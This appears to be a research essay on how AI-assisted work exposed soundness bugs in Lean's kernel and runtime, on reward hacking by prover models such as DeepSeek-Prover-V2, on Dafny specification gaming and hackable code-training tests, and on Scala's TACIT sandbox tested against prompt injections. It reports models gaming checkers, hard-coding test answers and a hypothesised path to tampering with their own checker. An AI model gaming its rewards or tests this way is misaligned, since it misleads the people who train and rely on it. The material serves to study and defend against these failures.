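In February 2026 Tristan Stérin reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq proof, often with shorter proofs than the original human-written ones. A model that understands a proof language this well is also well equipped to look for flaws in it, and by July models were helping people find flaws in Lean's kernel.

Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 report a soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. A hostile tactic could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The practical danger was small because the tactic had to run in the same process as the kernel, where hostile code already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

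### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, three days after Lean's developers released the fix for Hulin's bug, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained none of the placeholders that Lean programmers use for unfinished steps.

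On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says the first fix came one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

When Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of data type definition, it dropped part of the definition before checking it, so a badly typed expression in that part went unchecked. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source files does check such expressions, so a proof had to bypass it to exploit the flaw. De Moura calls the flaw an implementation bug, not an error in Lean's theory, which puts it in the same class as the compiler errors in Wasmtime.

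Unlike Hulin's bug, this one also worked against comparator, because the bad expression survived in the exported proof. The proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda. That version did check the part that the official kernel dropped, but it wrongly accepted the expression because of an unrelated flaw, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week earlier.

This weakens the argument for independent checkers but doesn't refute it. Two checkers seldom fail on the same proof by accident, because their flaws are usually in different places, but someone can deliberately write a proof that exploits flaws in both. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, this bug made that easy because the official kernel ignored one expression entirely, so the author could use that expression to exploit the other checker's flaw. The author still needed a separate flaw in each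 checker, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

The reason two such flaws came to light within about a week is less clear. According to the postmortem, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find the bug. If he is right, several groups may start finding the same old flaws at about the same time, and defenders have less time between a model's release and the first attack.

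Kumar knew that his disproof was false. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the announcement of a public bet about false proofs, explains that he used the bug playfully to promote his company, which relies on a competing checker that he co-wrote. It adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could discover the cheating. Because this was a deliberate promotional demonstration, it is good evidence that the attack was possible but no evidence that mathematicians were unknowingly accepting false proofs from models.

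### A flaw that the official kernel and nanoda shared

Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to strengthen the kernel and the code around it. Five fix soundness flaws, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and two of those flaws had affected comparator. Most of the other changes add checks that nobody had yet shown to be necessary.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported a flaw in how Lean's kernel reused earlier comparisons, according to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026. To save time, the kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal. If the first expression equaled the second and the second equaled the third, it treated the first and third as equal without comparing them. This inference was not always valid under the kernel's comparison method, so the result of a comparison could depend on which ones the kernel had made before.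 An OpenAI agent used the flaw to produce two different proofs of False, both of which nanoda rejected.

A different flaw in the same release is more troubling for the idea of relying on a second checker. The kernel sometimes failed to recognize that a value was a proof, and so skipped a safeguard that applies only to proofs. nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False, so getting it past both checkers did not require combining two unrelated flaws. After fixing the faulty function, the developers found a copy of the old version in another part of the kernel and had to fix that too.

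| Flaw in Lean's official kernel | Would another checker have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (Collatz) | nanoda yes, if up to date; lean4lean had the same flaw |
| Equality depending on earlier comparisons | nanoda yes, and so would a newer tool by Breitner |
| Value not recognized as a proof | nanoda no; Lean's developers believe lean4lean was unaffected |

lean4lean shared the Collatz flaw because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel's code. This is an ordinary thing to do when the existing kernel is the best description of how Lean should behave, but it means that a different programming language does not guarantee an independent checker. nanoda and lean4lean had different blind spots, so a user who ran both alongside the official kernel would probably have rejected all three false proofs.

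In his August postmortem, de Moura still recommends independent checking, on the added condition that users keep every checker up to date. That seems right, since a second checker would have helped with two of the three flaws. But checkers are more likely to share a mistake than their separate authorship would suggest, especially when the later ones follow the first.

Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 describe further defensive checks and three soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found. Some of these issues may be the same as the August flaws, since Lean's monthly versions often include earlier patches. The counts in different announcements therefore cannot simply be added together.

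### Three dozen checkers

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more people to write checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs each checker on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Lean's official kernel and two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, each rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but several newer entries accepted at least one.

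A good checker must also accept valid proofs, or people will stop using it. The official kernel accepted all 150 valid proofs in the arena, nanoda accepted 148, and lean4lean accepted 143. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to using more than one checker. nanoda checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 16 minutes of processor time. The official kernel took about twice as long, and lean4lean took 40 minutes.

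These scores are encouraging but don't show how a checker will perform against a new attack. The tests cover mistakes people have already thought of, and the developers of the main checkers have had time to fix them. The 36 entries also aren't all independent, because several are variants of one another. The arena is probably most useful for stopping known mistakes from returning in new checkers. A similar set of tests could have helped vm2's maintainers when later versions reopened earlier escapes.

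### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, thinks the trouble starts with how much Lean puts in its kernel. He wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* for Machine Logic in July, in response to the Collatz disproof. He acknowledged that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a terrible one the next day.

His argument is about how each system handles definitions. Lean's kernel has built-in support for recursive functions, which call themselves, and for complicated data types. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel has almost no support for either. Ordinary code outside the kernel builds each new definition from simpler principles and then proves that it behaves as intended. A mistake in that code usually just makes the proof fail. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long, so much less code has to be perfect. The Collatz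 flaw was in code that handles data type definitions, which this design would have kept out of the kernel.

The usual reply is that users of Lean and Rocq write programs and proofs in the same language and expect the kernel to evaluate the programs efficiently. They also want to store and recheck proofs, which might become enormous if every definition had to come from first principles. Paulson rejects part of this reply. He thinks these systems seem to need so much in the kernel because of the demand for stored proofs, and he questions whether storing proofs justifies the added complexity.

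HOL Light normally keeps no complete proof for a second program to check, so its users depend more on a single kernel, although that kernel is tiny. Lean's users depend on a larger kernel but can check their proofs with other programs. After the events of the summer, it is hard to be confident about which design is safer. As far as the public record shows, AI models searched Lean much harder than HOL Light, and the Java and vm2 cases show that a short list of flaws may just reflect a lack of interest in looking for them.

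Breitner's tool, lean-inductive-models, is a possible compromise. It is a step toward translating Lean's complicated definitions into simpler forms that a smaller kernel could check. Lean would keep its features, but the trusted base would include fewer of them. The tool caught both false proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the comparison flaw. If the approach works for the whole language, it will bring Lean quite close to Paulson's position.

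### The runtime beneath a verified program

A perfect kernel would still leave everything that runs underneath a verified program. In his March talk de Moura described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. "Not tested. Proved," his slides read. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, is that decompression undoes compression:

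$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d \quad \text{for every } d \text{ smaller than 1 gigabyte}$$

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a test of a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know about the proof and give up too early. Claude then ran the program on automatically generated inputs more than 105 million times over about 19 hours.

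It found no memory errors in the verified Lean code. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". The result is impressive given how many memory errors people have found in the C version over the years.

Claude found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and supports every Lean program. When a program asked for a very large block of memory, the size calculation exceeded the largest number the computer could represent and wrapped around to a small one. The runtime then reserved a tiny block, and later code wrote past its end. When the report appeared, the error affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval. Claude also found that a false size in a file's header could crash lean-zip, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads those headers.

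Neither error contradicts the theorem. The equation above applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not cover a malicious archive. Every proof about a Lean program also assumes that the runtime works. Earlier tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler, similarly found bugs only in the unverified code around the verified stages.

Bugs in Lean's runtime can also undermine the kernel. One of the flaws fixed in August was in the counters that Lean uses to decide when it can free an object's memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, such a counter could overflow while the object was still in use. An attacker could use the resulting error to make the official kernel accept a proof of False. nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's runtime, but lean4lean is written in Lean and does.

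The same August release replaced an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean's developers warned that bugs in older versions could in rare cases give wrong answers and make Lean accept false results. Lean's trusted base included this general-purpose library as well as the logic whose foundations mathematicians had debated for years.

### Compiled code as evidence

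Some proofs require long calculations that the kernel is too slow to do. Lean lets a user compile the calculation into machine code, run it and accept the answer as a proof. This makes the compiler and the runtime part of the trusted base for that theorem.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a flaw in Lean that it had found while testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The flaw involved a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition in Lean's logic returned an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not. The company used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

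The kernel applied its rules correctly but received a false answer from the compiled program. As in Wasmtime, proofs about the language did not cover the machine code. This flaw is less dangerous than the ones in the kernel because users can detect it by asking Lean which axioms a theorem depends on. The list includes an extra axiom for the compiled calculation. Readers can then reject the proof or examine it more closely, but they will miss the problem if they look only for the checkmark.

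A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory error within about 90 minutes of the report, and the project adopted it about 90 minutes later. Removing the remaining disagreement between the definition and the compiled code took five days. The flaw remained for everyone using a stable version up to 4.33.1 until they upgraded.

### A bet on the next false proof

The Lean project responded quickly to these problems, and experts soon understood the false proofs that people showed them. Two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas disagree about how long that will last. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of an important result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny from experienced Lean programmers before they find the flaw.

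Thomas, whose job is writing and reviewing Lean's tactics, bet that it will not. He expects more soundness bugs and thinks models will use them. But he also thinks a proof built on a flaw will look strange to anyone who inspects it with enough different tools, as the Collatz disproof did. Exporting the proof also lets people examine it without running the author's code. Because he trusts the reviewers more than the kernel, his argument gives little assurance to anyone running a service that accepts proofs or programs automatically.

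Max bet that a false proof will survive. Both men agree that Lean's designers did not intend it as a "border-wall against malicious agents", but Max puts more weight on how companies train their models. Lean checks every proof automatically, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, but false proofs that it accepts would earn rewards too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, had already learned to use a flaw this way. Max also wonders whether OpenAI searched for all the soundness bugs it reported, or found some because its models were cheating during training.

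## Models that learned to use flaws during training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to prove theorems and used Lean to decide which of the model's proofs earned a reward. The trained model had a way of getting unfinished proofs accepted, although DeepSeek had not been looking for flaws in Lean. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task.

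### How a checker's verdict trains a model

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple form of reinforcement learning from a checker. In each round of training, the model tried to prove 256 theorems, 32 times each. A proof received a reward of 1 if it passed Lean's check and 0 if it failed. The training program then adjusted the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the successful proofs more likely.

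The method, called group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others on the same theorem. In its original form, an attempt with reward $r$ gets the weight

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 32 rewards. If half the attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, its weight is about 5.6. A proof that exploits a flaw therefore has the most influence on hard theorems, where honest attempts fail.

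In an earlier stage of training, DeepSeek's model attempted theorems it had not yet solved, and the proofs that passed became training examples for its next version. A wrongly accepted proof does damage here too, because the next version learns to imitate it.

### From one accident to a habit

Suppose a model triggers some flaw by accident once in a million attempts. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except DeepSeek's 8,192 proofs per round.) If $p$ is the chance per attempt and $N$ the number of attempts, the chance of triggering the flaw at least once is

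$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a flaw, a mathematician who checks a thousand proofs has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it at least once. The chance rises to about 63 percent for a training run of a million attempts and 95 percent for three million. At 8,192 proofs per round, DeepSeek's model would make a million attempts in about 122 rounds.

The reward then raises $p$. Suppose each success doubles it. The first accidental success takes a million attempts on average, the second another 500,000, the third 250,000, and so on. After 19 successes, about half of all attempts use the flaw. This takes about two million attempts, about half of them before the first success.

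Real training is less regular. A single success may have no lasting effect, and the trick may work on only a few theorems.

### The unfinished proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek released the model on 30 April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems translated into Lean. The small one solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often made unusual use of a part of Lean's library that deals with the sizes of sets. They described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and printed two of the proofs.

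The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, questioned both proofs in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Neither seemed to prove anything substantial. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI for mathematics, agreed that something looked wrong, because the proof he read ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Less than three hours after Wang's message, another participant ran one of the proofs through a different proof checker, which classed it as unfinished.

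Forum members also checked the 439 proofs that DeepSeek had released for MiniF2F, an easier collection, and found one false proof of the same kind. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a summary for DeepSeek's researchers, therefore counts at least three affected proofs. In June, George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, used an independent tool to check the large model's main result, its 49 proofs for that benchmark, and they all passed. He still lowered the score to 47, because mistakes in translating two of the problems into Lean had made them too easy.

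The small model's 13 extra solutions are much more doubtful. By August 2025 DeepSeek had revised its paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the flaw on several PutnamBench problems. The original paper suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model also wrote the false MiniF2F proof, because it credits that group of solutions to a system in which a model of that size wrote the detailed proofs. One forum member suspected the large model instead. DeepSeek used the same problems in training, so the false proof may have become a training example, though nobody has shown that it did.

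### How the proofs passed, and what would have caught them

The false proofs used a tactic that searches Lean's library for a useful next step. When the tactic finds nothing that completes the proof, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and normally prints a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a certain kind of expression elsewhere in the proof could suppress that warning. Lean then dropped the theorem without passing it to the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program apparently relied on Lean's messages, so a proof that produced no error or warning received the full reward.

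Rute first called the problem a soundness bug, but another forum member objected because the kernel never received the proof and so had made no mistake. The flaw was in Lean's front end, which reads source files and reports problems to the user. DeepSeek made the problem worse by counting any proof that produced no warning as successful.

As Rute points out, running the kernel again on all the finished theorems would have found nothing wrong, because the false theorem was missing from the output. Using Lean to list the axioms that the theorem depends on would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. The tool that Tsoukalas used also catches this kind of false proof, because it starts from a list of the theorems that a submission must contain. Newer versions of Lean print the missing warning, so even a check based on messages would probably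 have worked with one of them.

During the investigation, Thomas Zhu found an unrelated flaw in the newest version of Lean that could leave the placeholder out of the list of axioms, although Lean did print an error. A checker that looked only at axioms could therefore have failed on this version, just as one that looked only at messages would have failed on the old version.

### Whether the model searched for the flaw

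Zhu at first called it impressive that the model had cheated its checker, but he didn't think it was unusual. He wrote that models often cheat in reinforcement learning, and that this one only had to try the tactic once to discover that it worked. Rute wondered why a model that could finish any proof this way had not done so everywhere. Another participant guessed that the training had not gone on long enough.

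Zhu began to think that the model had discovered and exploited the flaw when he realized that the detour through the sizes of sets suppressed the warning. The detour had no mathematical purpose in the proof he examined, and the small model had produced it "completely out of the blue". The trick needed both the tactic and the detour. If, again using invented numbers, each appeared independently in one attempt in a thousand, both would appear together in one attempt in a million. The small model used the combination often enough for DeepSeek to mistake it for a skill, so training had very probably strengthened it.

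The model may not have known about the missing warning. It found the 13 extra solutions in a mode that writes proofs without reasoning first, so there is no record of a plan. The training process searched by trying many variations and keeping those that scored well, which can work even if the model has no idea why a proof passes. By contrast, the person who found a flaw in Lean's kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 knew what he had found.

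Training is less likely than a deliberate search to find a flaw that takes many steps to exploit, because the model must either try the whole combination by chance or earn a reward along the way. Forum members discussed whether a prover might learn to run operating-system commands from Lean and tamper with its own checker. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data contained no examples of it. Alex Meiburg replied that a model might first call an outside program to calculate a large number, earn a reward for the resulting proof and so learn to run commands, then later use one to change a test it kept failing. Zhu accepted the criticism. Nobody had seen a prover do this, but Meiburg's account is plausible because calling an outside program is useful in itself.

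### The same habit under a newer Lean

The behavior was still present in 2026. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems with Lean 4.15.0. They compared independent attempts with a tree search, which breaks a problem into steps and makes more attempts at the steps that score well. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed the proofs that depended on the placeholder.

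| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems accepted as solved | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Four times as many independent attempts brought five more accepted solutions, but only one passed the audit, so the unaudited scores greatly exaggerated the benefit of the extra attempts. The tree search produced more real solutions and also more false ones. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search itself, which may only have given the prover more chances to succeed at something it already tended to do. Two other provers produced no false proofs of this kind.

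These results are somewhat surprising because forum members had reported in 2025 that newer versions of Lean print the warning and that an earlier version of the same checking server caught the false proofs. Vamshi and Yang write that the proofs passed a standard scan for the placeholder's name. If that scan covered only the source text, it would have missed a placeholder inserted by a tactic, which may explain the difference.

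### Dafny programs that satisfied the wrong specification

A model can also earn rewards it doesn't deserve from a checker that works perfectly. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a specification of what must be true when a function finishes, and the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks and tested it on 265 others. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. Tan anticipated some cheating, so a program received no reward if it altered the specification or used certain language constructs that switch verification off.

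The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Given how the rewards work, Dafny must have verified between 53 and 58 percent of the programs at that point. Tan then examined five test tasks whose outputs he had logged during training. For one of them, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program always returned zero. For another, the specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it.

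Dafny was right to accept both programs. If $a$ is the program, its verdict guarantees that

$$a \text{ satisfies the specification given}$$

which is a different claim from

$$a \text{ satisfies the specification intended}$$

An unsoundness bug would let Dafny accept a program that violates its specification. Here the program met its specification but didn't do what was intended, because the specification was poorly written. Researchers call this behavior specification gaming, and it would continue even if Dafny were fully proven sound. In a language sandbox, the equivalent is a program that does harm within the permissions its host gave it.

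Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from gaming. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty and for flaws in their specifications, and kept 1,149. The same kind of training on these tasks raised the average test reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. These scores are lower partly because the tasks are harder, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much the model had gamed the first set. Training that let the model read Dafny's error messages and retry did better, raising the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

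DeepSeek's prover benefited from poor specifications as well. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss a MiniF2F problem with an incorrect Lean translation. A competing prover failed to solve it, but DeepSeek's model exploited the error.

### Two models trained with different verifiers

These cases don't show whether the checker caused the behavior or the model would have cut corners anyway. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two copies of the same model with different checkers. The models had to find a rule that distinguished eastbound toy trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car."

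The weaker verifier checked only that the answer sorted the given trains correctly. A model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule. The stronger verifier renamed all the trains and cars before checking the answer, so a list of names would fail while a real rule would still work.

The copy trained with the weaker verifier began to exploit it partway through training, and the gap between its reward and its score under the stronger verifier kept growing. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, this is the best evidence here that a weak verifier can cause reward hacking, though it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

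Helff and colleagues tested models that companies had already released. Those trained by reinforcement learning from checkers, including GPT-5, used such shortcuts, while older models such as GPT-4o used none. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. This fits the weighting described earlier, which favors a trick most where honest attempts fail. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. Some answers disguised the list of names as a rule. The released models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment.

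### An audit of code-training environments

For ordinary programming tasks, the checker is usually a set of tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong solution, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes reported bugs in real software. For each task, an attacking model wrote code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing change and the reference fix on the same inputs, and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

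| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference on a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first two attackers could read up to 30 lines of the reference fix. A model in training could not, so the last row is closer to real training. The right-hand column is the safer measure, because two good fixes may differ on cases that nobody specified. Even so, the same tests looked much weaker against the newer model, so a training environment that seemed adequate for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next. The tasks came from only two software projects, and the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

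Rajan also examined the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on 5,016 records of an AI agent fixing bugs. Its developers had kept a record only if the agent's fix passed the tests. In a sample of 873 fixes, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference on a case the bug report described. A model reviewed these differences and classified 6.9 percent of the sample as wrong. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random numbers the tests used and looked up stored answers.

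After a second model reviewed the fixes, the share judged wrong was 6.4 percent if both reviewers had to call a fix wrong and 10.5 percent if only one did. No human labeled the cases. Rajan doesn't claim that these examples made the trained model worse, and he cites another experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on new problems.

The same audit included a hack of a Lean task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1. An attacking model got a proof accepted by using a custom tactic to disable the kernel's type check. Lean doesn't confine tactics, so a training environment that checks proofs this way would reward a model for interfering with the checker.

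Weak tests are hard to fix. When Rajan had a model write additional tests to block the hacks, 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. In one experiment, a model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. New tests need checking against both a correct solution and the hack they are meant to block.

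### Testing verifiers before training

Finding such weaknesses before training takes less work than finding them in a finished model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes first fuzzing the verifier with many deliberately wrong answers to see which ones it accepts. He wrote flawed verifiers for arithmetic answers, for structured commands that call other software, and for short programs, along with a stricter version of each.

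The flawed verifiers accepted 83, 87 and 56 percent of the wrong answers respectively, while the strict ones accepted none. A few checks accounted for most of the difference. The verifier for programs gave credit for printing the expected text. Removing that rule cut its error rate from 55 to 26 percent, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

Ray also measured how quickly a simple search could find a weakness using only the rewards. For arithmetic, two queries were enough in 94 of 100 trials, and four were enough in all 100. Flaws like these are far easier to find than the one-in-a-million accident, and a model would encounter them almost immediately in training.

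Ray planted the flaws himself and drew the answers from a fixed set of templates, so these rates don't describe real verifiers. He also didn't train a language model. His strict verifiers scored perfectly only on the kinds of mistake he had thought of, and the DeepSeek flaw depended on a combination that few people would have thought to test. Fuzzing is still worth doing because it takes few resources and removes the flaws that a model would find first.

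### Whether the habit spreads

A model that has learned one trick in one checker may be harmless elsewhere, and the small DeepSeek model somewhat fits this pattern. In one set of 200 physics problems, Vamshi and Yang saw signs of its trick on only one, and none of those attempts passed. They suspect that the model knew too little about the physics library to build the rest of the proof, so the result may reflect a lack of skill more than a narrow habit.

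Rajan cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which found that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

A narrow habit endangers a language sandbox only if the sandbox has the same flaw as the training environment. A broad habit would be more serious, because the model might deliberately look for flaws in a sandbox it had never encountered. None of the studies of provers and verifiers described here tested for that, since they measured rewards and accepted answers, not attempts to escape. The safest response is probably to use the strictest available proof checking during training, even if it slows training down, as a forum member recommended in Rute's thread after the DeepSeek case.

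## Scala's safe mode for code written by AI agents

AI agents often write a short program and run it immediately, with access to someone's files, email or network. In 2026 Odersky, who created Scala, and his colleagues proposed running such a program only if the Scala compiler can establish which of these resources the program uses. In their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), the agent submits Scala code instead of calling tools directly, and a server compiles the code and runs it if it compiles.

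TACIT's security depends on the compiler, the runtime, a library of about 1,000 lines and, if the host wants one, a small language model on the user's machine. It is designed for code written by an untrusted model, which may be working for an attacker. Its type checker therefore has to meet a much higher standard than the Rust Project sets for Rust's, because the Rust Project's security policy assumes that the user's code is trustworthy.

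Scala's safe mode uses a language sandbox because it is meant to prevent a leak that an ordinary sandbox can't stop. Suppose an agent may read a confidential contract and may also send text to the company that hosts its model. A container that permits both actions can't prevent the agent from sending the contract to the company. Preventing that requires tracking the contract's text through the program.

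### A secret that only a pure function can process

Suppose the note-keeping service wants an agent to check that users' passwords are long enough without seeing them. The host reads the password file and puts each password in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can't open the wrapper, but it can call the wrapper's `map` method, which applies a function to the hidden value and puts the result in a new wrapper.

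The agent could try to pass `map` a function that copies the password into a file. Scala's capture checker, an extension of the type checker, prevents this. It adds a capture set to a value's type, which lists the capabilities that the value may use. Let $f$ be a capability to write to some open file. A function that measures a password's length needs no capabilities, while one that saves the password needs $f$, so the two functions have different types:

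$$\text{length} : \text{String} \to \text{Int} \qquad\qquad \text{save} : \text{String} \to^{\{f\}} \text{Unit}$$

Unit is the type of a result that carries no information. In simplified form, the checker lets a function with capture set $C$ stand in for one with capture set $D$ only under this condition:

$$(A \to^{C} B) <: (A \to^{D} B) \quad \text{if } C \subseteq D$$

The `map` method accepts only pure functions, which have an empty capture set. Since $\{f\}$ is not a subset of the empty set, the compiler rejects `save` and the program never starts.

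Hiding the file inside another object doesn't help, because an object that can write to $f$ has $f$ in its own capture set. Opening a new file inside `map` fails too, because the library function that opens files needs a capability. The checker also limits how long a capability lasts. The host can give a program access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects the program if the block's result still holds that access.

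If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real value on a separate channel. To summarize a secret document, the agent can pass the wrapped text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary.

### What safe mode forbids

This protection fails if a program can remove a capability from a type while keeping the capability, and several features of ordinary Scala allow this. Scala's *Safe Mode* is a subset of the language without those features, and TACIT compiles all of an agent's code in it.

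| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| No unchecked casts or pattern matches | They can give a value a type that omits its capabilities |
| No use of the library module for unsafe capture operations | Its functions suspend parts of capture checking |
| No "unchecked" annotations | They tell the compiler to skip a check |
| No reflection at run time | It reaches code by name, where the checker cannot follow |
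| Capture checking always on, including for changes to stored data | An empty capture set must mean that a function holds no capabilities |
| Only safe global objects and functions | A library call could otherwise have effects that no type mentions |

According to Scala's reference pages, one function in the forbidden module runs a block of code without recording which capabilities it uses. Library authors sometimes need that, but an agent could use it to make `save` look pure.

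TACIT also requires a setting that stops null from belonging to every object type. Scala's 2016 unsoundness depended on null. The type system doesn't track exceptions, even though an error can carry information out of a function. Requiring a capability for each operation that can fail would be impractical because so many ordinary operations can. Instead, the host catches errors at runtime and can wrap them like any other secret.

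### Library code that is merely assumed safe

Some harmless library code needs features that safe mode forbids. A cache, for example, stores earlier results in a variable that the checker doesn't track. Once its programmer has made sure that code outside the cache can't observe this, they can label the cache `@assumeSafe` so that agents may call it. The compiler doesn't verify the label. The software company VirtusLab points out that agents must not be able to use the label in their own code, because they could then exempt themselves from the rules.

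The label resembles Java's `doPrivileged`, since in both cases a programmer vouches for code that untrusted programs will call. Scala's default is stricter. Java's developers kept adding packages to a list that applets could not use, whereas safe mode excludes a global object unless someone has compiled it safely or vouched for it. Inside a component that safe mode admits, someone still has to notice each dangerous function and hide it with a second label.

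The compiler contains the list of standard-library parts that agents may use, and Scala's developers expect to revise that list. In *What's in the Box*, Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2025) described adapting much of that library, about 31,000 lines of code, to capture checking. Their changes included five unsafe casts and 25 places where they manually removed a capture set. A careful reviewer could examine these 30 places, which are far fewer than the privileged methods in Java's library.

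The rule about libraries covers only global objects. A host can pass an agent an object from any module, safe or not, and must ensure that the object's methods do no more than the host intends. The confused deputy problem of the Java sandbox could therefore recur if a host's own library is carelessly written.

### The experiment with two models

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a secrets folder that held access keys, a database and confidential documents. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each through the same 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as plain text.

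In 120 of the trials, the agent had one of 12 ordinary tasks and encountered one of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. Some were simple requests in developers' notes or code comments. Others imitated system messages, faked an error that only a password could fix, or described the secrets as test data. The most direct ones supplied complete Scala code for reading the secret files.

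In the other 11 trials, the user was the attacker. The user asked openly for secrets in five of these trials and used a pretext in six, such as an administrator's urgent need to replace passwords. A trial counted as secure if no secret text appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Secrets wrapped, all trials | Plain text, injections | Plain text, malicious users | Plain text, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
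| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 91.6% |

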